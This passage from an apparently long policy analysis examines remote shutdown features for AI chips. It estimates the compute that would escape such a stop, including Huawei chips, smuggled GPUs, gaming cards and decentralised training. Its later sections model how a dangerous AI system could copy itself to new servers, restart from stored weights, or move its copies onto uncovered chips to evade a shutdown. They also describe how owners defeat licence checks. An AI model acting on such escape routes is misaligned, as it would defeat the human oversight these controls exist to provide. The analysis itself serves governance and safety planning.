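Shortages limit exports too. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt and leads a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the faster-memory version of the 950 at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is about half of the roughly 320,000 chips of that version that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in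 2026.

### A common rule for makers outside China

South Korea's Rebellions and FuriosaAI, Japan's Preferred Networks and Britain's Graphcore also design AI accelerators. These companies account for only a small part of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's database omits them along with other makers.

A government could reach most accelerator makers outside the United States through their suppliers. TSMC makes advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and several smaller designers. Two US companies, Synopsys and Cadence, supply much of the software used to design such chips. The United States already claims authority over some foreign-made chips if their production relies on US technology, and it used that power in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. It could use the same power to make TSMC refuse any accelerator design that lacked an approved remote-disable feature. If South Korea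 set the same condition for makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a designer would have trouble avoiding the rule by moving to Samsung's factories.

Such a rule works because the designers would lose something by refusing. Huawei has already lost most of what the United States could threaten to withhold. It has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, SMIC makes its new processors, and it has turned to Chinese suppliers for memory, so a threat to cut it off from TSMC would have little effect. Washington could offer to restore Huawei's access in return for a remote-disable feature, but it would have to give up the controls that keep Huawei's output low.

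The stockpile of TSMC dies also shows how a supplier rule could fail outside China. A factory can check whether a design contains an approved feature, but Huawei obtained millions of dies that the rules should have kept from it. The rule would also need to require checks on who is placing each order.

### Smuggled Nvidia chips

Smuggling moves compute into China, where a US order has less effect. It doesn't add to the world total, because Nvidia has already sold the chips.

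Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country legally imports the GPUs, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

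Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024, but stresses that the number is very uncertain. 100,000 chips would equal 32,000 H100e if all were A100s and 100,000 H100e if all were H100s. For 2025, there are only reports of particular shipments, some worth several billion dollars and others involving at least tens of thousands of chips. A Financial Times investigation found that chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months.

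Dollar values give only a rough idea of computing power. At the prices in Epoch AI's table, $1 billion would buy 40,000 H100s or 27,000 of the newer B200s, which equal 68,000 H100e. The real figure could be lower, because smuggled chips probably cost more and some of the money may have paid for complete servers. If smugglers kept up that pace throughout 2025 and brought in only B200s, they would have added about 270,000 H100e. Together with 100,000 H100s from 2024, that would have made China's share of world compute about 7% at the end of 2025 instead of 5.5%, counting Cambricon in both figures.

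Legal cases confirm that the trade exists, though they can't show its full size. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for DeepSeek. Dorsey (2026), arguing for the Chip Security Act in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, cites a smuggling ring with $2.5 billion in sales that US authorities broke up before the US–China summit in Beijing in May 2026. At the same prices, that would buy at most about 170,000 H100e. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. By September 2026 The Straits Times described smuggling of Nvidia's most advanced chips as continuing "in modest quantities".

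A requirement for a remote-disable feature would not affect chips smuggled before it took effect. Nvidia could publish licensing firmware, but someone who had bought a GPU illegally would have no reason to install it.

Chips sold after the requirement took effect would be harder to use without permission, at least if they used offline licensing, which Petrie designed with smuggling in mind. The importer of a smuggled GPU could keep applying for licences and forward the files to China, but the GPU would still stop working when the authority ended all renewals.

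That protection would last only until someone defeated the licence check. Smugglers' customers physically possess the chips and face no inspections, and a successful attack could be worth billions of dollars to the trade. Smugglers would also prefer legacy chips while they could still find them. An authority should therefore count smuggled chips as uncovered unless tests show that the feature can withstand attacks by a well-funded owner.

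### Whether a switch would drive buyers to Huawei

China raised the possibility of remote shutdown before any US law required it. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it attributed its claims about the H20 to US AI experts, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). The regulator offered few details. Transformer suggests that the US tracking bill helped cause the alarm.

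Chinese authorities later steered buyers away from Nvidia. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* (2025) reported that Beijing had blocked or discouraged purchases over security concerns. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* reported that in 2026 the authorities directly recommended that companies switch to Chinese chips, while customs disputes and US conditions on the use of the more powerful H200 held up deliveries. Nvidia's chief executive said its share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

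These events don't show how much the fear of a switch mattered, because the United States had banned sales of the H20 in April 2025, three months before the summons, and China had its own reasons for wanting a domestic chip industry. Customers in Europe, India or the Gulf might react differently, since they have no domestic equivalent of Huawei to support. But if a proposal to track chips can give a government grounds for suspicion, an off-switch with a US-held key would give it much stronger grounds.

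Critics of the Chip Security Act argue that foreign customers who distrust US control could turn to Huawei, leaving more of the world's compute outside US reach. Nvidia also worries about losing market share this way. Even if every new Nvidia chip had a mandatory shutdown switch, lower sales might reduce the share of the world's compute that the switch could reach.

The shortage of Chinese chips makes this unlikely to happen on a large scale soon. If a quarter of Nvidia's 2026 output went to customers outside the United States, they would receive about 5.8 million H100e. Huawei could replace only 15% of that even if it exported everything it made. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an Ascend sold to Egypt is one fewer for a customer in China. Exports would move uncovered compute between countries without adding to it, unless the extra demand led Huawei to produce more.

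Software also ties many customers to Nvidia. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, which is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese laboratories still relied largely on Nvidia hardware to train their models, then ran the finished models on domestic chips.

These ties are weaker for companies that only run models. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 with versions adapted for Huawei's chips, and Tom's Hardware reported that two large Chinese cloud companies offered it within hours. Running a model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. By Epoch AI's rough prices, the version of the 950 with faster memory matches Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar but offers less than a third as much 4-bit computing per dollar. Huawei has since told customers that this version's price would rise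 by 60%. If Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 does not include that increase, the chip could fall behind the B300 in bandwidth per dollar too.

The argument about lost customers may grow stronger towards the end of the decade. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, and Nvidia's usable memory to fall from 73 times Huawei's in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. It still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Export revenue could speed up Huawei's progress. A common rule for makers outside China would at least stop buyers from switching to a Korean or Japanese chip without the shutdown feature, and buyers might distrust the feature less if several governments held the key jointly.

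### A switch under Chinese control

China could require its own remote-disable feature and keep the keys. It would have to deal with only a few chip designers, most of whose advanced production depends on SMIC. It could also order data-centre operators to turn machines off, which would require no new hardware. Huawei said in September 2026 that it had supplied more than 1,000 large Ascend systems to over 370 customers, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. With a remote-disable feature, officials would not have to contact all of those customers in an emergency.

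If a US-led authority could stop 85% of the compute outside China, and China had 4% of the world total, the authority could stop about 82% of the world's compute. A Chinese switch that worked on 85% of China's compute would raise the worldwide share to 85% and reduce the amount that could not be stopped by just under a fifth. Most of the rest would be outside China, on legacy chips and chips whose owners had not complied.

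The two governments would still need to act together. One might refuse to stop its chips because it suspected the other of using the incident as an excuse to halt its AI industry. With separate keys, neither country could force the other to stop.

If the United States and China shared keys and a shutdown command needed both governments' signatures, either could block a shutdown by refusing to sign. If chips instead needed a licence signed by both governments to keep running, either could shut down the other's AI industry by withholding its signature. China has already objected to an alleged US shutdown switch in chips it bought, and Washington would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese one in American data centres. Separate national keys therefore seem much more likely.

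### A treaty with verification

A treaty could require both countries to install the feature and stop their chips under agreed conditions. Ansari describes several proposals of this kind. Belfield has called for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ramiah and colleagues have called for a "Global Compute Pause Button" that combines offline licensing, chip registers and limits on computation.

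Each side would need to check that the other had installed the feature and that it worked. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including enforcement hardware on the chip, are also the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. If work had begun in April 2026, when he published his paper, those mechanisms would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

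Some of that delay might be avoidable, because checking that a data centre has stopped is simpler than checking what it is computing. Ansari considers power monitoring ready to detect large computing sites, but not able to tell AI training from other heavy computing. This would matter less during a full shutdown, when inspectors would mainly need to see a large drop in power use. Infrared imaging can also reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. Neither method would reliably find a small cluster in an ordinary building. No published study measures how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training.

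Ansari also warns that hardware rules are easiest to introduce while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Growth at SMIC and the Chinese memory makers is already reducing that concentration. A treaty signed later would have to cover more factories and more chips already in use, and a country with its own complete supply chain would have less to gain from signing.

### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

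The United States and China moved closer on AI during the autumn. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what it calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, calling the subject AI rather than "super intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The published accounts do not mention a shared shutdown system or chip inspections.

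US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

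The incident channel is the nearest thing to a joint emergency stop in these accounts. If a dangerous system escaped onto Chinese machines, US officials could warn Beijing and ask it to shut them down. China could then act through its data-centre operators, even if the chips had no remote-disable feature. But the accounts include no duty to comply, no deadline for answering and no way to confirm that the machines had stopped.

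Bessent also said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Such restrictions limit China's total compute while its own chipmakers are short of memory. They also shift more of its new compute to Huawei and Cambricon chips, which only Beijing could require to have a shutdown switch.

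## Consumer graphics cards

Households own tens of millions of chips that can run AI models, and neither the US nor the Chinese government could shut them down by contacting a data-centre operator. A consumer graphics card is a circuit board that produces the images in video games, and its processor does the same kind of arithmetic as a data-centre GPU. According to Nvidia's specifications, its RTX 5090 gaming card performs about 42% as many 8-bit operations per second as its H100 data-centre GPU.

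The totals used so far leave out consumer graphics cards. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's flagship AI GPUs but not its gaming GPUs, though it notes that some AI practitioners use gaming GPUs. Most proposals for controlling chips, including Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act, also leave out consumer cards.

### An estimate of the compute in consumer cards

Manufacturers shipped 44.8 million desktop graphics cards in 2025, according to Peddie's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, they shipped 12.5 million desktop cards, and Nvidia sold about 6.1 million more units for notebooks and compact PCs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026). Together, these total about 18.6 million. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year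 record despite soaring memory prices* (2026), estimated about 20 million.

Nobody counts how many cards are still in use. Peddie's firm forecasts the number of desktop cards in use, but its forecast for the end of 2029 rose from 172 million, in a report carried by I-Connect007, to 183 million a quarter later, in *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* (2026). The low case below assumes 150 million cards, all in desktops. The high case assumes 300 million, which is four years of desktop and laptop sales at the mid-2026 rate.

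Most of these cards have too little memory for the more capable AI models, so the estimate counts only those with at least 16 GB. The best public evidence on memory comes from a monthly survey by Steam, the online games shop run by Valve. The low case adds up the shares of individual card models that Steam (2025) listed for November 2025. The high case uses the memory shares for November 2026 from ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). It assumes a 1% share for 32 GB cards, a figure ITHome doesn't give.

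Each card's speed relative to an H100 comes from the makers' specifications. For the 16 GB and 24 GB groups, the relative speed is an average weighted by each model's share in the 2025 survey.

| Memory | Example | H100e per card | Low: share of 150 million | Low: million H100e | High: share of 300 million | High: million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | RTX 5070 Ti | 0.15 | 6.2% | 1.40 | 17% | 7.65 |
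| 24 GB | RTX 4090 | 0.21 | 1.8% | 0.57 | 2.3% | 1.45 |
| 32 GB | RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 0.34% | 0.21 | 1% | 1.26 |
| Total | | | 8.3% | 2.2 | 20.3% | 10.4 |

The result is 2.2 to 10.4 million H100e across 12.5 to 61 million cards, or 4–19% of the roughly 55 million H100e of AI chips sold by the end of 2026. Including cards with 8 or 12 GB of memory, at about 0.08 H100e each, would add 13 million H100e to the high case.

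The memory shares are the weakest input. Steam users choose whether to take part in the survey, so the mix of countries and machines changes from month to month. In one month, the RTX 5070's share rose by 6.55 percentage points while the share of users with Chinese as their language rose by 30.7 points (Thubron, *Steam's hardware survey just flipped*). Valve had also just admitted that its software misreported the memory of some cards (PC Gamer, 2026).

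Between October and November 2026, the share of systems with 16 GB fell by more than nine points and the share with 24 GB by three. Owners can't have replaced that much hardware in a month, although ITHome thought the change showed the rapid spread of new mainstream cards. Using October's shares would raise the high case to about 16.5 million H100e.

Even when the survey figures are stable, the memory categories probably include some machines without a large graphics card. In November 2025, 0.59% of systems reported 32 GB of video memory, but only 0.34% had an RTX 5090, the one mainstream gaming card with that much. When 16 GB became the most common amount, HotHardware attributed this to a quirk in how Steam audits systems, because older and cheaper cards still dominate. The low case avoids this problem by counting named models, but it misses cards too rare to be listed.

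The estimate also applies a survey of Steam users to every graphics card. People who never use Steam may own weaker cards, which would make both cases too high. Omitting Apple computers has the opposite effect, because some of them have far more memory available to an AI model than any gaming card.

### Memory and home internet links

A fast card is of little use for running a model that doesn't fit in its memory. The memory has to hold all of the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. Developers can shrink the parameters by rounding them, which is called quantisation. At 4-bit precision each parameter takes half a byte, so a 32 GB card can hold about 56 billion parameters with 4 GB left for the text the model is processing.

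DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up about 336 GB. If 4 GB is left free on each card, the model needs 17 cards with 24 GB of memory each, or 12 cards with 32 GB each.

Suppose 17 people in different homes each contribute an RTX 4090 with 24 GB. Each card holds a few of the model's layers and passes its result to the next one. To produce a token, which is a word or part of a word, the signal has to go through all 17 homes in turn:

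- R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, or 18.5 GB. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB per second from its memory, so the cards need about 18 milliseconds between them.
- Each transfer carries about 14 kilobytes. That takes about 6 milliseconds on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, plus perhaps 30 milliseconds of delay between homes. Seventeen transfers take about 610 milliseconds.

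The group therefore produces about 1.6 tokens per second, and a 1,000-token answer takes more than ten minutes. If the same cards were in one building, with a delay of a tenth of a millisecond per transfer, the answer would take about 20 seconds. The scattered group could work on many answers at once, since each card is idle most of the time. The group's upload links could in principle carry about 170 tokens per second in total. That would suit someone processing many documents better than someone who needs one quick reply.

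The cards also belong to millions of people who switch them off. If the average computer were available for six hours a day, the estimate would fall to between 0.5 and 2.6 million H100e at any moment. If only 1% of those owners took part, it would fall to between 5,500 and 26,000 H100e. More than a million people did lend their computers to Folding@home, which simulates proteins, when it began studying the coronavirus in 2020. Someone who broke into home computers wouldn't need permission, but would still face slow connections and limited memory.

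### Training on scattered machines

Training a model takes much more memory than running one. The standard method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so a single 24 GB card can train a model of only about 1.5 billion parameters.

Decentralised training divides the work among machines in many places, connected by ordinary internet links. In the simplest arrangement, each participant has a full copy of the model and regularly exchanges changes with the others. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one exchange at 16-bit precision is 20 GB, which takes over two hours to upload at 20 megabits per second. H100s in the same server could send it in a small fraction of a second.

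In 2023, Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo. Each participant trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging anything, and compression can further reduce the data exchanged. Later projects built on this idea.

| Project | Size and method | Machines | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, late 2024 | 10 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Up to 112 H100s on three continents | About 6 × 10²² |
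| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | 32 billion, further training of an existing model | Mixed, with open participation | A small addition to the original model's training |
| Node0, 2025 | 7.5 billion, trained from scratch | Open to consumer cards with 16 GB | Far below the largest runs |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion, trained from scratch | About 20 participants at a time, each with eight B200s | About 4.8 × 10²³ |

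The compute figures for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B assume the usual six operations per parameter per training token. INTELLECT-1 trained on one trillion tokens and Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion. Covenant-72B performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

Its participants had about 160 data-centre GPUs running at a time, equivalent to about 400 H100s. A remote-disable feature in those GPUs would work wherever they were, so scattering the machines doesn't by itself protect a project from a remote shutdown. It does make the project harder to stop by telephone, because there is no single operator to call.

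Node0, from the start-up Pluralis Research, is the better test of household hardware. It splits the model's layers among participants, so nobody has to store the whole model. Participants must send data at every step, and Pluralis relies on heavy compression to make this practical. In an earlier paper, its researchers trained models with billions of parameters over links as slow as 80 megabits per second, and reported that learning progressed as well as in a data centre.

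The largest of these projects, Covenant-72B, used about a thousandth of the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 does 3.4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day in training and an RTX 4090 does a third of that, matching Grok 4 in six weeks would take about a million RTX 4090s running day and night, which is most of the RTX 4090s in the low case. The actual number needed would be higher, because this estimate ignores the time lost to home internet connections.

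Epoch AI found in late 2025 that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. However, the early runs were tiny, which makes fast growth easier, and the recent growth came mostly from adding data-centre GPUs, so it is poor evidence that gaming cards could support similar growth.

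### Models that run on one card

A model that fits on one card avoids the problem of slow links. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run quantised models at home without monitoring by a cloud company. His example is the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, whose smaller models came with official instructions and compressed versions for local use.

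OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, runs in 16 GB of memory. OpenAI reported that the model did about as well on common tests as o3-mini, which the company had offered through its own servers since January. Epoch AI found that month that the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card matched the test scores of the leading models from six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that small models may be tuned more closely to the tests, so the real lag could be longer.

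Such a model's safeguards are also unreliable. Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove them within minutes.

For small models, the number of cards matters more than their combined speed. The 12.5 million cards in the low case could each run a separate copy of gpt-oss-20b, and the copies would need to exchange very little data if they worked on separate tasks. The cards could not together run a frontier model at a useful speed, because such a model needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, more than any one card has.

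### Where export rules draw the line

US export rules have already covered some consumer graphics cards. The October 2023 rules scored chips by multiplying their trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres was controlled only if it scored 4,800 or more.

At 8 bits, the RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, the RTX 5090 about 6,700 and the RTX 5080 about 3,600. Nvidia responded to the limit with the RTX 4090 D for China, which scores just under it. Tom's Hardware noted that the first version of the Chip Security Act would have covered some of these cards.

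A remote-disable rule with the same threshold would apply to few people. In the low case, there are 1.7 million RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 cards. They make up about 14% of the cards with enough memory but 29% of the compute. Makers could again design cards that fall just below the threshold.

### The case for covering them, and against

The main argument for including consumer cards is that demand could move to them. Gomes quotes a warning by Sastry and colleagues that people who can't get high-end chips have a reason to use larger quantities of weaker ones. If every data-centre chip had a switch and no gaming card did, a company avoiding the switch could fill a building with gaming cards. In China, workshops already rebuild RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory for AI work.

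Covering every consumer card would be very different from covering data centres, because a handful of companies own most data-centre chips, while 150 to 300 million graphics cards are spread among households, schools and small firms. A computer system could easily send each card a monthly licence, even at the ten million a day needed for 300 million cards. But if one in a thousand of those cards failed to renew each month, 300,000 would stop working, and some owners would have no picture on their screen.

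Privacy is a stronger objection. When a card renews its licence online, the issuer learns at least that the card is in use and its internet address. Over time, these records would amount to a register of home computers. Offline renewal would avoid the internet connection, but few households would carry licence files on memory sticks. Gomes, who favours hardware controls, also lists civil liberties and older hardware among the problems any such system must deal with.

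A narrower switch could turn off only the card's circuits for AI arithmetic. Games increasingly use the same circuits to sharpen their images, so owners would notice. AI models could still run on the ordinary graphics circuits, at perhaps an eighth of the speed on an RTX 5090.

Owners would also have plenty of time to defeat a remote shutdown. In 2021, Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards. Within weeks, it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced a complete way around it. A better design might take longer to defeat, but a single published method could spread to millions of owners.

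The feature would also spread slowly because sales of graphics cards are falling. Peddie expects them to drop to 33.6 million in 2028, after memory shortages pushed prices beyond what many buyers would pay. At the forecast rate of decline, makers would sell a total of about 71 million desktop cards in 2027 and 2028. If all of these had the feature and 170 million cards were in use, 42% of the cards in use would have it after two years, compared with 85% of data-centre compute under the earlier assumptions of 2.6-fold growth and full compliance.

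Gamers also keep old cards for a long time. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) concluded from the October survey that gamers were updating their software but keeping their hardware. The GTX 1650, which Nvidia launched in 2019, was still among Steam's ten most common cards in November 2026, according to UNIAN's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026). Cards that old add little compute, but the RTX 4090s and 5090s already sold could stay in use as long.

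A rule covering every household would therefore impose a large burden to control compute that is slow to reach and hard to combine. A rule for concentrations of cards makes more sense. It could require anyone who runs, say, several hundred gaming cards at one site to register and be able to shut them down, whatever use the cards were designed for.

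## What a stop that reaches only some chips would achieve

Every rule considered so far would leave some chips running, and how much that matters depends on the authority's goal. It may want to halt the training of a new frontier model, limit how many copies of a finished model can run at once, or prevent that model from running on any hardware anywhere. A stop that reached 50% of AI hardware could be enough to halt a training run, but even one that reached 99.9% would leave enough hardware to run tens of thousands of copies of a finished model.

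### Halting a frontier training run

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, usually in one place. The chips have to combine their results every few seconds, so they need very fast links. O'Gara and colleagues call this high-bandwidth communication a key requirement and say a frontier system typically has more than 100,000 H100s. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to keep the ability to halt advanced AI.

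Few organisations have that many chips, so an authority could halt their training runs with fairly low coverage if the right machines had the feature. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 20–30% of the AI compute in operation. Adding the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta brings the share to below half. Coverage of 50% could therefore stop all five developers if it included all their chips.

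The result would be different if the same 50% were spread evenly, covering half the chips in every cluster. A training run would crash when those chips stopped, because the others depend on their results. The operator could then reload the last saved version of the model and continue on the remaining chips at about half the speed. Covering every chip in the largest clusters would therefore do more to halt training than covering some of the chips in every cluster.

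### What a million uncovered H100e could train

Suppose a stop reaches 95% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The other 5% is one million H100e. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and in training it might achieve 40% of that. If someone joined the whole million in one cluster, it would perform

1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second,

or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ per day. Epoch AI's estimate for the training of Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cluster would match it in about 15 days.

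It would be hard to assemble the uncovered million H100e into a single cluster. That cluster would be twice the size of the Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses, which Epoch AI estimates had around 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The uncovered chips would more likely be scattered over many sites, and the largest site would determine how fast anyone could train a model without linking sites over the internet.

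| Size of cluster (H100e) | Time to match Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 15 days |
| 100,000 | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 40 years |

Frontier training runs have probably grown since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that their compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, though it has little data after early 2025. On that trend, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would need seven to ten times as much compute as Grok 4, and a million H100e would take three to five months to complete it. But the number of chips beyond the stop's reach would also grow. Five per cent of the 55 million H100e sold by then is 2.75 million, which could complete the run in five to seven weeks.

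Several sites could share the work over the internet, but they would lose much of their speed. Training a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 TB of memory at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, as much as 200 H100s have. Sites with less memory than that would have to split the model between them, as Node0's participants did. Larger sites could each hold a full copy, but sending one set of updates would mean transferring 2 TB, which takes 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, while a training step inside one data centre takes seconds.

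The scattered chips would also be of many kinds, such as A100s, Ascends and TPUs, which need different software. Each owner would have to agree to take part or not notice that their chips were being used.

Methods such as DiLoCo make the exchanges less frequent, but the largest decentralised run described earlier used only about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Ansari says it is unclear how far such methods can keep up with the frontier. He also describes Mueller's more sceptical view that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. So far, that argument applies much better to running finished models than to training new ones.

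### Cutting the number of copies

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so it matters much less that the chips are scattered. According to Barnett, the leading open-weight models take up about 1 TB. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, enough to hold such a model and leave about 280 GB for the tasks it is working on. Each group of 16 can run the model without a fast link to any other group.

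No public figure shows how many copies a million H100e could run, but a rough estimate is possible. Here a copy means one instance of the model working on one task, and the estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The chips have as much memory per H100e as an H100, which is roughly true of Nvidia's B200 and Google's TPU v7. A million H100e then makes 62,500 groups of 16.
- Each copy needs 7 GB of working memory, so a group can run 40 copies that share one set of parameters.
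- A chip can read its whole memory about 40 times a second, and each reading produces one token for every copy.

The million H100e could therefore run 62,500 × 40 = 2.5 million copies at once, each producing up to 40 tokens (about 30 words) a second. The working memory each copy needs is the least certain figure. The total would fall to 250,000 if each copy handled very long documents and needed 70 GB, and could be as high as 25 million if each needed only 0.7 GB.

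The maximum number of copies is proportional to the compute that remains.

| Coverage of 20 million H100e | H100e left | Copies that could run at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20,000,000 | 50 million |
| 50% | 10,000,000 | 25 million |
| 85% | 3,000,000 | 7.5 million |
| 95% | 1,000,000 | 2.5 million |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 99.9999% | 20 | 40 |

These are limits on capacity, and a dangerous system might not have been near the limit. If it was running a million copies before a stop with 95% coverage, the remaining chips would have room for all of them. The number of copies would fall in proportion to coverage only if the system had been using most of the world's compute, or if it could not restart the lost copies on other machines.

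### Leaving no hardware to run on

A shutdown would have to reach more than 99.99992% of 20 million H100s to stop a trillion-parameter model from running anywhere, because the model needs only 16 of them, or 0.00008%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. A smaller model can run on a single gaming card.

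Stopping chips also leaves the copies of a model stored on disks intact. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines, and that nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. The model could run again once someone connected one of those disks to enough working chips.

The worst case is an AI system that can obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report that examined extreme responses to such a system, including electromagnetic pulses and trying to shut down the global internet. He thinks even these might fail. He concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, because containing one afterwards might be too difficult.

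### Whether it is enough to govern new chips

Gomes argues that hardware rules can work without universal coverage, as long as they "govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem". He compares them with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and with the end of leaded petrol. Both allowed a transition of several years while new production had to meet stricter standards. Gomes considers legacy chips a real but not fatal limitation, and expects their share to fall as governed chips spread. He would rely on export enforcement, supply-chain tracking and inspections to deal with smuggled chips.

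He is right about the share, as the earlier coverage figures show. But the comparison with pollution works for only some purposes. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so cutting them by nine-tenths prevents most of the further damage. Cutting the number of copies of an AI model also helps in proportion, because each copy lost reduces what the system can do. But a training run needs a certain amount of compute in one place, and if somebody has that much in chips the shutdown can't reach, covering other chips won't prevent the run.

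Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter as new ones are added, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share. In the earlier example, where a tenth of new compute escaped the rule, coverage reached 85% after three years, but 146 million H100e remained uncovered. A single cluster with a tenth of that uncovered compute could match Grok 4's training compute in about a day.

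The disagreement comes partly from different aims. Gomes has in mind a milder system than an emergency stop. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report at regular intervals, and a chip that missed a report would lose some capability without shutting down at once. That could work well for supervising companies that mostly obey the law, since they keep buying new chips. In an emergency, though, the AI system that needs to be stopped might be running on old chips.

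### How much time a stop would buy

A partial stop could delay a dangerous project long enough for investigators to find it. Suppose a company is halfway through a training run as large as Grok 4's, on 500,000 covered H100e, with about two weeks to go. The authority stops those chips, and the company moves the run to a cluster of 50,000 uncovered H100e. The remaining half would then take almost five months. A cluster of that size is also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100e from signs such as their buildings, power lines and waste heat.

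A stop would delay a finished model much less. Copying 1 TB over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes, and the new copy can start as soon as it has 16 free chips. If someone had already stored the model elsewhere, the stop would not cause even that 13-minute delay. Models can become more capable when they run longer on each problem. Barnett says it would help if a model were dangerous only after using a very large amount of compute in this way, because it might then need a large cluster that governments already monitor.

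The authority also has to use the time well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, said it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to deal with a cyber intrusion immediately. He was discussing orders to AI companies, but officials would also have to investigate before stopping chips. Thierer also feared that a mandate would create a "false baseline of safety", where companies met the legal requirement and did no more. A high coverage figure could give a government similar false assurance if nobody paid attention to the chips left out.

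### Moving to uncovered chips

The table of copies applies to a system whose chips were not chosen to avoid a stop. In practice, anyone who expected a stop would choose uncovered chips. At 85% coverage, a system spread evenly over the world's chips would lose 85% of its copies, but it would lose none if its operator had already moved them all to uncovered chips. An AI system that understood the stop and had access to other machines could move its copies itself.

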